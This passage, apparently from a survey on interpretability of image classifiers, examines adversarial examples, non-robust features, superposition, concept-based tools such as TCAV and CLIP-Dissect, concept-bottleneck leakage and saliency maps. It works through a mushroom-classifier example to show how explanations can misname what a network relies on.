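For example, suppose y · f(x) averages 0.5 for the mushroom classifier's speckle feature, and an invisible change can shift the speckle value by 0.8. The worst-case average is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the feature now indicates the wrong class and is non-robust. If a cap-size feature also averaged 0.5 but the same change could shift it by only 0.1, its worst-case average would be 0.4 and it would count as robust.

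To test whether non-robust features are useful by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost no other features were useful. They took an ordinary photograph, say of a dog, and picked another class at random, such as "cat". They then searched for a tiny change to the pixels that made a trained network classify it as a cat, and stored the altered picture with the label "cat". To a person, the picture still shows a dog and the label is wrong. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

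With random labels, the visible content of a picture is almost unrelated to its label. The small change might still add a faint trace of something visible, so the team also built a stricter version that gave all pictures in a class the label of one fixed other class. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will misclassify normal dogs as cats. The table shows accuracy on the normal test photographs. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine, so guessing would score about 10% and 11%.

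| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels swapped by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The original network relied on the altered patterns, since changing them while leaving the visible content alone changed its answer. The new network's accuracy shows that those patterns also predict the class in normal photographs, so the original network's sensitivity to them was not just a malfunction. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. They warn that explanation tools designed to favour meaningful-looking results will hide such patterns.

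However, the formulas test only whether a feature remains predictive when the pixels change by a given amount, so a feature that people can name could still fail. The experiment also doesn't measure how much a normally trained network depends on these patterns when visible ones are available too.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that point. The team repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of medical images. The new networks reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The team also compared ordinary networks with networks given adversarial training, which discourages reliance on non-robust features.

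| | Tissue slides, normal | Tissue slides, degraded | Retina scans, normal | Retina scans, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.6% | 24.9% | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Adversarial training | 76.1% | 45.8% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The degraded images had blur, noise, altered contrast and similar damage. Ordinary networks did better than adversarially trained ones on normal images and much worse on degraded ones, as expected of networks that use shortcuts. The comparison is imperfect, because adversarial training can change more about a network than its use of non-robust features. The images were also only 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than the ones doctors read.

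Some adversarial examples don't involve predictive patterns. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained the same network several times from different random starting points, attacked one copy and checked whether the others reacted. If they did, the attack had probably changed a pattern in the data that all the copies had learned; if not, it had exploited a blind spot in one copy. The weakest attacks often exploited blind spots, while stronger ones mostly changed shared patterns. When the team designed attacks to avoid affecting the other copies, mild cropping, rotation and recolouring restored the original answer about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary attacks kept their wrong answer 95% of the time. So an invisible change that fools a network doesn't by itself show that the network relies on an invisible feature, although the explanation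 by Ilyas and colleagues seems to cover many cases.

### Whether the patterns are real features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the 2019 experiment only considered supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. They argue that a truly useful feature should help under other training methods too. They tried three methods that don't need labels, in which a network learns to give two altered copies of one picture similar activations, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove added noise. They used each of these methods, as well as supervised learning, to train networks on pictures that contained only robust or only non-robust features, then measured how well a simple classifier could predict the class from the activations. They divided each score by the score for normal pictures and took the lowest ratio across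 the four methods. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method, which is a good reason not to treat them as general facts about what cats or dogs look like. But Li and colleagues also assume that supervised networks use these features. Whether an explanation misdescribes a network depends on what that network relies on, so a tool that leaves out such a feature still describes a supervised network wrongly, even if the feature is useless to other networks.

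*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) poses a more serious challenge to the idea that people cannot name these patterns. It suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Such a detail may look like noise when an attack isolates it, even though it is part of a visible nose.

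To test this, they trained networks on altered pictures with random labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and tested them on pictures in which only robust features were useful. They made each test picture by changing a randomly chosen picture until its activation in an adversarially trained network matched that of a target picture. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, accuracy should have been at chance. Accuracy was between 21% and 23% on the CIFAR-10 test sets, compared with 10% for guessing, and between 24% and 31% on the nine ImageNet classes, compared with 11% for guessing.

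This shows some overlap, but not how much. With labels swapped by a fixed rule, the CIFAR-10 figures fell to between 11% and 14%, barely better than guessing. Springer and colleagues consider these a lower bound, because any robust features the network learned would lower its accuracy. The dog's nose is only an illustration, since the experiment doesn't identify which patterns overlap. But if they are right about many cases, a tool that reports "nose" for a network that relies on nose texture is using too broad a label, a milder error than naming something unrelated.

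People may also see more in these pictures than researchers assumed. Buckner reports an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at images made to fool networks, many of which seemed to be nonsense, and guessed which label a computer would give. They did better than chance on most of the images. But choosing the right label from a short list is much easier than describing the pattern unprompted.

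Buckner adds a third category, the artefact, to signal and noise. The method of processing introduces an artefact, which can still be useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light is coming from, but its shape depends on the lens, and nobody standing in the scene would see it. The Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing is similar. When a sum of smooth waves approximates a sudden step, it overshoots next to the step. The overshoot shows where the step is but gives the wrong height for it. Some non-robust features may likewise be artefacts of how a network processes images.

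A pattern that people cannot see can still be real rather than an artefact. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Whether something is an artefact can also depend on what people want from the data, since a film director may add lens flares on purpose. One test Buckner suggests is triangulation, which means studying the same question with several different methods and trusting the results they have in common. The results so far are mixed. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks with different architectures could learn from the same altered pictures, whereas Li and colleagues found that the features in such pictures were much less useful under other training methods.

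A network can rely on an artefact as much as on anything else, so calling a pattern an artefact doesn't excuse an explanation that misdescribes it. But whether a pattern is an artefact does affect what a correct explanation would look like. The term "lens flare" is only informative to people who know something about lenses. Similarly, a faithful description of an artefact inside a network might have to mention the network's own processing, which words for objects, parts and colours can't describe.

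### Interference between features

Recent work offers an explanation of adversarial examples that needs no unnamed features. It starts from superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than its activation has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activation, and with more features than dimensions the directions can't all be perpendicular, so they overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that a network reads for feature j as

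reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all features except j. The product vⱼ · vᵢ measures overlap and is zero for perpendicular directions. Suppose "car" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features. A normal photograph contains only a few of them, so if two are present at full strength they add 0.2 to the reading for "car". An attacker who raises all 100 by just 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real car would.

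In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues could calculate the best attack from these overlaps, and a standard search found nearly identical attacks. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. The theory also explains why some attacks work on several networks. Attacks on one network also worked on another 98% of the time when the training data had forced both networks' features into the same arrangement, but 5% of the time when the arrangements were unrelated.

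The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues squeezed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into a layer with two dimensions before the final answer. The overlaps between classes then predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that turned "truck" into "car" also raised "ship" and lowered "horse". With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer narrowed. If overlap in that layer were the main cause, a wider layer should have helped. Stevinson and colleagues say only that interference is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

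In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their small networks, adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, a real image network, they had to measure superposition indirectly with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoder reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In an ordinary network's last stage, strong attacks activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries as normal pictures did. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training reduced the number of features on hard tasks but increased it on easy tasks when the network had spare capacity, which contradicts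 a simple link.

Interference weakens the inference that changes people can't see involve features they can't name. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the change to the truck photograph adds a predictive pattern that people can't see. If interference is responsible instead, every feature involved could have an ordinary name, and the attack works by changing many of them slightly. A tool that reports "car" for the attacked truck would then read the network's activation correctly but leave out how that reading arose.

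Interference alone doesn't explain why a network can learn to classify normal photographs by training on pictures that look mislabelled. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the tiny changes made to those pictures contain faint combinations of features that are also useful on normal pictures, but they haven't tested this. Testing it would require identifying what the changes activate inside a network and checking whether it has a name. Stevinson and colleagues mainly studied the final layer, where each direction already has a name because it stands for a class such as "truck", unlike directions in earlier layers.

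## Explanations limited to a list of human concepts

When a network relies on something missing from a tool's list of human concepts, such as the mushroom's speckle, the tool's output depends on how the tool works. Some tools test one concept at a time, some pick the best name for each neuron, and some models have the list built in, so that every answer is supposed to pass through it.

### Testing one concept at a time

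*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user picks a concept, such as "striped", and a class, such as "zebra". TCAV checks whether pushing the network's activation towards the concept raises the network's score for the class.

1. The user collects pictures that show the concept, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random pictures. The tool records the activation each picture produces at one layer.
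2. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them.
3. For each zebra picture x, it computes a directional derivative, which is how fast the "zebra" score rises as the activation moves a tiny distance along v.
4. It counts how often that derivative is positive.

In symbols, with f(x) for the activation and h for the part of the network that turns an activation into the class score,

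S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

TCAV score = (zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra pictures)

The score uses only the sign of S(x), so a concept with a strong influence and one with a barely detectable influence can both score 1. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. To screen out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. At one layer, this test removed a spuriously high score for "dotted" in zebras.

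Step 2 is only a probe, but step 3 amounts to an intervention because it measures how the output responds to a change in the activation. TCAV can therefore show that a network relies on a direction but misname it. The "basketball" direction, for example, may represent "orange". When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, possibly because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures.

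### The red cap in numbers

The mushroom classifier shows how large the error can be. Let s be +1 if the cap is red and −1 otherwise, with both values equally common. Let u be the speckle statistic, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let its correlation with s be 0.9. Suppose the layer holds only these two numbers, and the model's score for "poisonous" is 0.1s + 0.9u.

The simplest concept vector is the average activation for red caps minus the average for the rest. Red caps average (1, 0.9) and the others (−1, −0.9), so the difference is (2, 1.8), or about (0.74, 0.67) when scaled to length 1. The directional derivative is 0.1 × 0.74 + 0.9 × 0.67, or about 0.68. A vector for cap colour alone would be (1, 0), with a derivative of 0.10.

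TCAV uses a trained classifier instead of a difference of averages, which can help. If the layer stores the colour exactly, the classifier can separate the two sets by s alone and ignore the speckle. But if the layer stores s plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, speckle also becomes useful evidence that a cap is red. If the noise and the remaining variation in speckle are both bell-shaped, the best linear classifier has a vector of about (0.65, 0.76), which gives speckle even more weight than the difference of averages does.

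| How the "red cap" vector arises | Vector | Derivative | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap colour alone | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 1 |
| Difference of averages | (0.74, 0.67) | 0.68 | 1 |
| Trained classifier, noisy layer | (0.65, 0.76) | 0.75 | 1 |

Changing the cap from −1 to +1 with the speckle fixed moves the model's score by 0.2, while the same change in the speckle with the cap fixed moves it by 1.8. The model relies nine times as much on the speckle as on the cap, yet red caps get the highest possible TCAV score. If the model ignored the cap and used u alone, the difference of averages would still give a derivative of 0.60 and a TCAV score of 1.

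The significance test doesn't detect this, because every repetition produces nearly the same vector. If speckled and smooth caps were equally common in both sets of pictures, speckle would no longer help to tell the sets apart, and the vector would point along cap colour. But someone would have to suspect the speckle before choosing such pictures. Kim and colleagues also suggest training vectors for related concepts against each other, such as "striped" against "dotted" and "meshed", but this too requires the alternative to be on the user's list.

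TCAV works better when the concept a network relies on is among those tested. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each one, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on them. For cabs and cucumbers, TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps of the same networks identified the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. So TCAV can be a good way to decide between two named concepts, but it doesn't show when the network relies on a third.

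### Choosing a name for each neuron

Other tools start from a neuron and look for a concept that fits it. One is *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which has a list of 1,197 concepts. For each neuron, it finds the 0.5% of positions in its labelled pictures where the neuron responds most strongly. It then scores how much those positions overlap with the areas labelled with each concept, and keeps the highest-scoring concept if the overlap exceeds 4%.

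A 4% match requires little overlap. Suppose a neuron responds strongly over 100 square centimetres of pictures, dogs cover 100 square centimetres of the same pictures, and the two areas share 8. The overlap is 8 / (100 + 100 − 8), or 4.2%, so the neuron can get the label "dog" even though 92% of the area where it responds strongly lies outside dogs.

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron will score badly if its concept is missing from the list, but a related concept may still clear the threshold. In one case the tool chose "crosswalk" for a neuron that a person had described as "horizontal lines". A reader who trusted "crosswalk" would not expect the neuron to respond to window blinds. The team also asked human raters whether the tool's labels described the picture regions that activated each neuron. Among neurons that people could interpret, the raters accepted 37% of the tool's labels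 in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% of labels written by people.

Bau and colleagues also found evidence that some neurons line up with human concepts. They rotated the activations of a 256-neuron layer, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%. If concepts were spread equally over all directions, the rotation should have made no difference. But the rotated layer still contained the same information, and a network could use it to give the same answers. Finding few neurons that match concepts is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks nameable concepts, since those concepts may lie along directions that no single neuron represents.

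To avoid outlining concepts by hand, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) built *CLIP-Dissect*. It uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, to score how well any text fits any picture.

1. CLIP scores every word on a list against every picture in a probe set. The default list is the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The tool records how strongly the neuron responds to each picture.
3. It picks the word whose scores across the pictures best match the neuron's responses.

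CLIP-Dissect's last step returns the closest word on the list, even if the match is poor, unless the user adds a threshold. It therefore fits the third premise more closely than Network Dissection, which leaves many neurons unlabelled.

Oikarinen and Weng tested it on neurons in the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, whose correct names are known because each neuron stands for one class, such as "sea lion". The table shows how similar in meaning the chosen labels were to the correct ones, according to a separate language model, with 1 as the maximum.

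| Word list | Probe pictures | Similarity to the correct name |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's class names | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| 20,000 common words | ImageNet | 0.53 |
| 3,000 common words | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| 20,000 common words | CIFAR-100 | 0.37 |

When the correct name was on the list, the tool nearly always found it or something very close. With the other lists it returned substitutes, and these got worse as the list shrank or the pictures became less like the training data. This is direct evidence that a fixed list produces substitutes where a name is missing. But the missing names were ordinary, and a close substitute such as "seal" for "sea lion" would do little harm. The experiment doesn't show how far off the label would be for a pattern with no name.

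A tool can choose the wrong name even when the right one is on its list. CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection were compared on 267 final-layer neurons in a scene classifier whose correct names were on the list both tools used. CLIP-Dissect chose the correct name for 58% of them and Network Dissection for 44%. Nobody knows the correct names for neurons inside networks, but Oikarinen and Weng judged CLIP-Dissect's descriptions of 500 randomly chosen ones and found 65.5% to be a good match.

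### How the probe pictures change the answer

The drop from 0.53 to 0.37 came from changing the pictures while keeping the words and the network the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues studied this problem by explaining one small scene classifier with two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20K and Pascal.

Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on whether it used the ADE20K or Pascal image collection. Neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal, and neuron 384 was labeled "washer" with one and "bicycle" with the other. Both labels might have been partly right, since a neuron can respond to several things, but the label from one collection usually scored below the 4% threshold on the other.

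TCAV's vectors changed too. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed a vector for each of 32 concepts from each collection and compared the two versions. The average cosine between them was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, although the classifiers behind the vectors recognised their concepts well. Many directions can separate pictures with a dog from pictures without one, and the one a classifier learns depends on what else differs between the two groups. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20K ones, so the dogs' surroundings probably differ between the collections as well.

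A third method predicted the network's answer from the concepts that people had labelled in each picture. With labels from the ADE20K dataset, it explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With labels from the Pascal dataset, it explained the same answer by "plaything" and "road". Few readers would believe the second explanation. The first is easier to believe because it matches what people expect to see in a hockey arena, but it may be no more faithful to the network.

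Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe pictures that resemble the network's training data. This avoids explanations like "road", but it can make a substitution harder to detect. For the mushroom classifier, a matching probe set would preserve the correlation that makes "red cap" look right. A set with many smooth red caps would give a different vector. The difference between the two vectors would be a useful warning, though it would not reveal what the network relies on.

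Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network first detects a bed and then infers the room. The study also raises doubt about this assumption. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could learn each concept from a standard network's activations. On a scale where 100% is perfect, the median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes they were meant to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43%, higher than any of the five concepts in its explanation (toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door). If bathrooms are easier to detect from a network's activations than bathtubs are, the network may not be recognising bathrooms by their bathtubs. This is only indirect evidence, because the classifier used activations from a different network than the one being explained, and a weak bathtub signal could still contribute to the answer.

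### Longer lists and names fixed in advance

Some omissions can be fixed by adding more concepts to the list. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) trained image models that learn their own concepts, and found some that a standard set of human part labels did not cover. These included two with ordinary English names, a ship's mast and the blaze on a dog's face. The labels were too coarse to match the blaze.

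However, people can only use a list up to a certain length. In an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues with 125 participants, those who checked a picture for 8 concepts spotted 72% of those present, compared with 57% for those who checked for 32. When asked how many concepts an explanation should have, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64.

Newer tools keep the list short but fit it to each class. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, ask a language model for 25 concepts per class, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. CLIP then scores how well each concept fits each region of each picture. The tool holds these scores fixed and finds, for each concept, the activation pattern that best rebuilds the network's activations from them. Most similar methods instead find patterns in the activations first and leave people to name them.

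To test the result, Akash and colleagues delete the most important patterns and measure how much the network's predictions worsen, with higher scores for larger declines. They compare their method with FACE, which finds patterns without naming them.

| | Names fixed first | FACE, without names |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.902 | 0.939 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.880 | 0.919 |
| Photographs of the retina | 0.954 | 0.863 |

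Akash and colleagues attribute their method's lower scores on everyday pictures to its restriction to named concepts. FACE can use any pattern that affects the decision, including ones nobody could interpret, while their method recovers only patterns its vocabulary can name. The gap is small, though, and their method scored higher on retinal photographs. Increasing the number of concepts per class from 25 to 100 raised its ImageNet score to 0.956. These results are evidence against the view that a human vocabulary must miss most of what matters to a classifier.

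But the test deletes an activation pattern, which may include more than the concept it is named after. In the mushroom example, the pattern that best rebuilds the activations from "red cap" is (1, 0.9), the same direction as the difference of averages. Deleting it from a typical red mushroom lowers the model's score from 0.91 to 0, and speckle accounts for 0.81 of that 0.91 drop. A high deletion score shows that the pattern labelled "red cap" matters, but testing whether the colour itself matters would still require recolouring a cap.

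### Building the concepts into the model

TCAV and neuron labelling explain an existing network, whereas a concept bottleneck model has named concepts built into its design. Its first part, the concept encoder, takes a picture of a bird and predicts values for concepts such as "black wings" and "medium-sized". Its second part, the head, receives only those values and predicts the species. If the design works as intended, the explanation is faithful by construction. A user can also correct a wrong concept value and rerun the head, which researchers call a concept intervention.

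There are three ways to train such a model. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the labelled concepts, and the head learns to predict the species from the true labels. In sequential training, the head learns from the encoder's predictions instead. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to reduce

λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the answer)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ at zero, the result is an ordinary network whose middle values have names for no good reason.

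A concept's value can contain information that its name doesn't cover, which is called leakage. Suppose a mushroom model has the concept "red cap", with values between 0 and 1. The encoder could give 0.95 to a speckled red cap and 0.75 to a smooth one. Both values correctly count as "red", so the concept's accuracy is perfect, but the head can use the difference between them to separate poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. Joint training encourages leakage because the extra information reduces the error in the answer with little loss of concept accuracy.

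*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a tissue sample, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. If the model detects signs of spread in the sample, it may encode them in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade will then also change the hidden information about spread, and the recommendation may shift for reasons unrelated to grade.

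A model can also base a concept on the wrong evidence without any such trick. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers covered the part of a picture that showed a concept. The models still gave values for the concept, presumably inferred from the rest of the picture. A bottleneck limits what the head receives, but it doesn't control how the encoder computes a concept such as "beak".

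### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y before anyone looks at the concepts. The mutual information I(c; y) is the amount by which knowing c reduces it. For concept i, with true value cᵢ and the model's value ĉᵢ, the leakage about the answer is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

The concepts-task leakage (CTL) score is 0.3 if the true colour of the cap removes 40% of the uncertainty about whether a mushroom is poisonous and the model's "red cap" value removes 70%. A similar score measures how much a concept's value reveals about the other concepts.

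Leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on a simple artificial dataset. Both had over 99% accuracy on the concepts and about 99% on the answer. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true values, one model did as well as a head trained on true values from the start. The other's accuracy was 30 percentage points lower, because its head depended on something the true values didn't contain.

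Across eight datasets, including bird photographs and skin lesions, a higher CTL score correlated with a larger loss of this kind. The correlation ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84. Scores were close to zero for independently trained models with strictly yes-or-no concepts, as expected, because such values have no decimals that could carry extra information.

Parisini and colleagues then looked for causes of leakage. Removing a large share of the concepts from the list increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a head too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. Raising λ reduced leakage but never to zero, and setting it too high made the models worse at the task. Leakage is substitution by a related concept. In the mushroom table, the list has no entry for speckle, so training puts the speckle under "red cap".

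Computing the score requires true concept labels for comparison, so it can't be computed directly for models whose concepts come from a language model. The score also doesn't identify what has leaked. A high value for "tumour grade" could come from signs that the cancer has spread, which a doctor might want the model to use, or from the effects of the hospital's scanner.

### The case for leakage

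*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. A list of concepts is complete only if the picture adds no information about the answer once the concepts are known. Real lists are almost never complete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Lists written by language models don't solve this, since models built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. With an incomplete list, a model without leakage must give worse answers, and few people will use it.

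Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defines benign leakage, in which each concept's representation has two parts, one for the named concept and a remainder. Together, the remainders should hold everything relevant to the answer that the named concepts lack. Information about a named concept should stay in that concept's own part, so that correcting the concept has the intended effect. A mushroom model with benign leakage would keep colour under "red cap" and speckle in the remainder. To encourage this, training also penalises wrong answers when all the named concepts have their true values.

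The main demonstration uses photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One model has no leakage, and the other has the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed values that the head can use freely.

| | No leakage | With 500 unnamed values |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Quality of the concept predictions (100 is perfect) | 93.9 | 93.7 |

The model with unnamed values also responded well to corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five values with the largest weights in each model's head. On average, the two models' lists had 4.3 values in common, almost as many as the lists from two copies of the model without leakage. This suggests that both models use the named concepts in much the same way, which is a reason not to call only one of them interpretable.

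The largest weights can be a small part of the total. Five weights of 1 add up to 5, while 500 weights of 0.05 add up to 25. The leaky model's accuracy at identifying birds was 26 percentage points higher. Most of that gain presumably came from the unnamed values, so a list of named concepts leaves out the main reason the model identified those additional birds correctly.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that any model with an incomplete list of concepts gives only partial explanations, whether it leaks or not. That is right about why a bird belongs to its species, but less convincing about why the model gave its answer. If the head receives only 22 yes-or-no values, those values fully determine the answer, even when that answer is wrong.

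The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that explanations from leaky models are partial, that some of these models almost stop responding to corrections when the concept list is incomplete, and that worries about shortcuts are legitimate. But the paper sets shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks. This is a serious gap for anyone who relies on the explanation, because the 500 unnamed values could encode a shortcut while every named concept looks sensible.

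Parisini and colleagues concede that an incomplete list forces a choice between lower accuracy and leakage, and that concept models may not suit some tasks with the data available. They accept unnamed values as a possible remedy if the model doesn't rely on them too heavily. They are more critical of concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers. In earlier experiments on the bird photographs, researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts from such a model and its accuracy hardly changed, so the named concepts can't have contributed much to its accuracy.

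Parisini and colleagues point out that a poor response to corrections always indicates leakage, but a good response doesn't rule it out. In concept embedding models, more leakage can even accompany a better response, because training includes corrections and the model can learn to store extra information where those corrections will select it.

Where the extra information is stored matters more to a reader than how much there is. If it is hidden in the decimals of the "red cap" score, the name misleads, and correcting the concept has unpredictable effects. If it is in a separate set of unnamed values, "red cap" can keep its meaning, and the explanation can include the fact that something else contributed. The reader then knows that something is missing instead of mistaking it for part of "red cap". The unnamed values remain unexplained, however, and according to Parisini and colleagues there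 is no general method yet for interpreting them.

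## Explanations shaped or selected to look meaningful

A tool that works from a network's activations or gradients, without a list of concepts, could in principle find the mushroom classifier's speckle. But human preferences often influence a later step. Some tools adjust a picture until it looks natural or tidy. Others find unnamed patterns, then label them and score how well the labels fit.

### Feature visualisation

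Feature visualisation produces a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The procedure described in *Feature Visualization* (Olah and colleagues, 2017) starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron, adjusts every pixel slightly to raise the activation, and repeats.

Generating pictures to activate a neuron can separate the features that activate it from those that merely appear alongside them in photographs. One such picture seemed to show the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues generated several pictures that differed from each other, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur texture instead. The photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

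Without further constraints, though, the procedure mostly produces noise and fine patterns that mean nothing to people but strongly activate the network. Olah and colleagues think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples. To get a readable picture, researchers add a prior, which is a preference for some pictures over others that doesn't come from the network. There are three main types:

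- A frequency penalty discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the picture at every step. It removes noise but also discourages real fine detail, such as edges.
- Random transformations shift, rotate or resize the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.
- A learned prior comes from a second model trained on real pictures. It gives the most photographic results, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network and which from the prior.

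A frequency penalty can be written as a subtraction. The procedure maximises

a(x) − λ R(x)

where a(x) is the activation for picture x, R(x) measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For the mushroom classifier, R(x) is almost the same as the speckle statistic. In the earlier calculation, the model's score for "poisonous" was 0.1s + 0.9u, where s is +1 for a red cap and −1 otherwise, and u is the amount of speckle. If the penalty subtracts 1 for each unit of speckle, the procedure maximises 0.1s + 0.9u − u, or 0.1s − 0.1u. The best picture is then a smooth red cap, which the model would class as edible. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit, the total is 0.1s + 0.4u, and the best picture is still speckled. Random shifts and rotations would do less harm, because they barely change an average over the whole cap.

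Some of the noise that a prior removes is uninformative. Olah and colleagues trace part of it to operations that shrink the picture inside the network, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. A frequency penalty suppresses both these artefacts and any fine patterns the network relies on in real photographs, and the finished picture doesn't show which it has lost.

### Smoothed saliency maps

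A saliency map scores each pixel of one picture by its influence on the answer. The simplest version uses the gradient,

M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

where S(x) is the network's score for a class. A large value means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a lot. These maps usually look noisy, with bright pixels scattered across the picture.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, acknowledge that the noise might be faithful, since the scattered pixels could be central to the network's decision. They favour another explanation, that the gradient fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. In one example, they changed a picture so slightly that people could see no difference and the network's answer stayed the same, yet the gradient at a single pixel swung widely. Their remedy is to add random noise to the picture many times and average the resulting maps:

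smoothed M(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noiseᵢ)

They found that about 50 copies were enough, with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values.

The fluctuations are a reason to average the maps regardless of how they look. But Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare with, and they chose the amount of noise by looking at the results. They also judged the maps partly by whether the highlights fell on the object and not the background. This criterion counts against a correct map whenever the network relies on the background. For example, if a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a correct map should highlight the grass.

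The averaged map also describes how the network responds to noisy copies of the picture. The noise is strong enough that it could hide a faint speckle, so the map might miss a pattern that the network relies on in the original. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the smoothed maps as more interpretable and better aligned with human expectations, which is a judgement about how plausible they look.

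Some tools multiply the map by the picture before displaying it, which makes the map look sharper but can hide part of what it would otherwise show. If the software stores black as 0, the displayed map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network has correctly recognised the ball.

### Hidden features and early sanity checks

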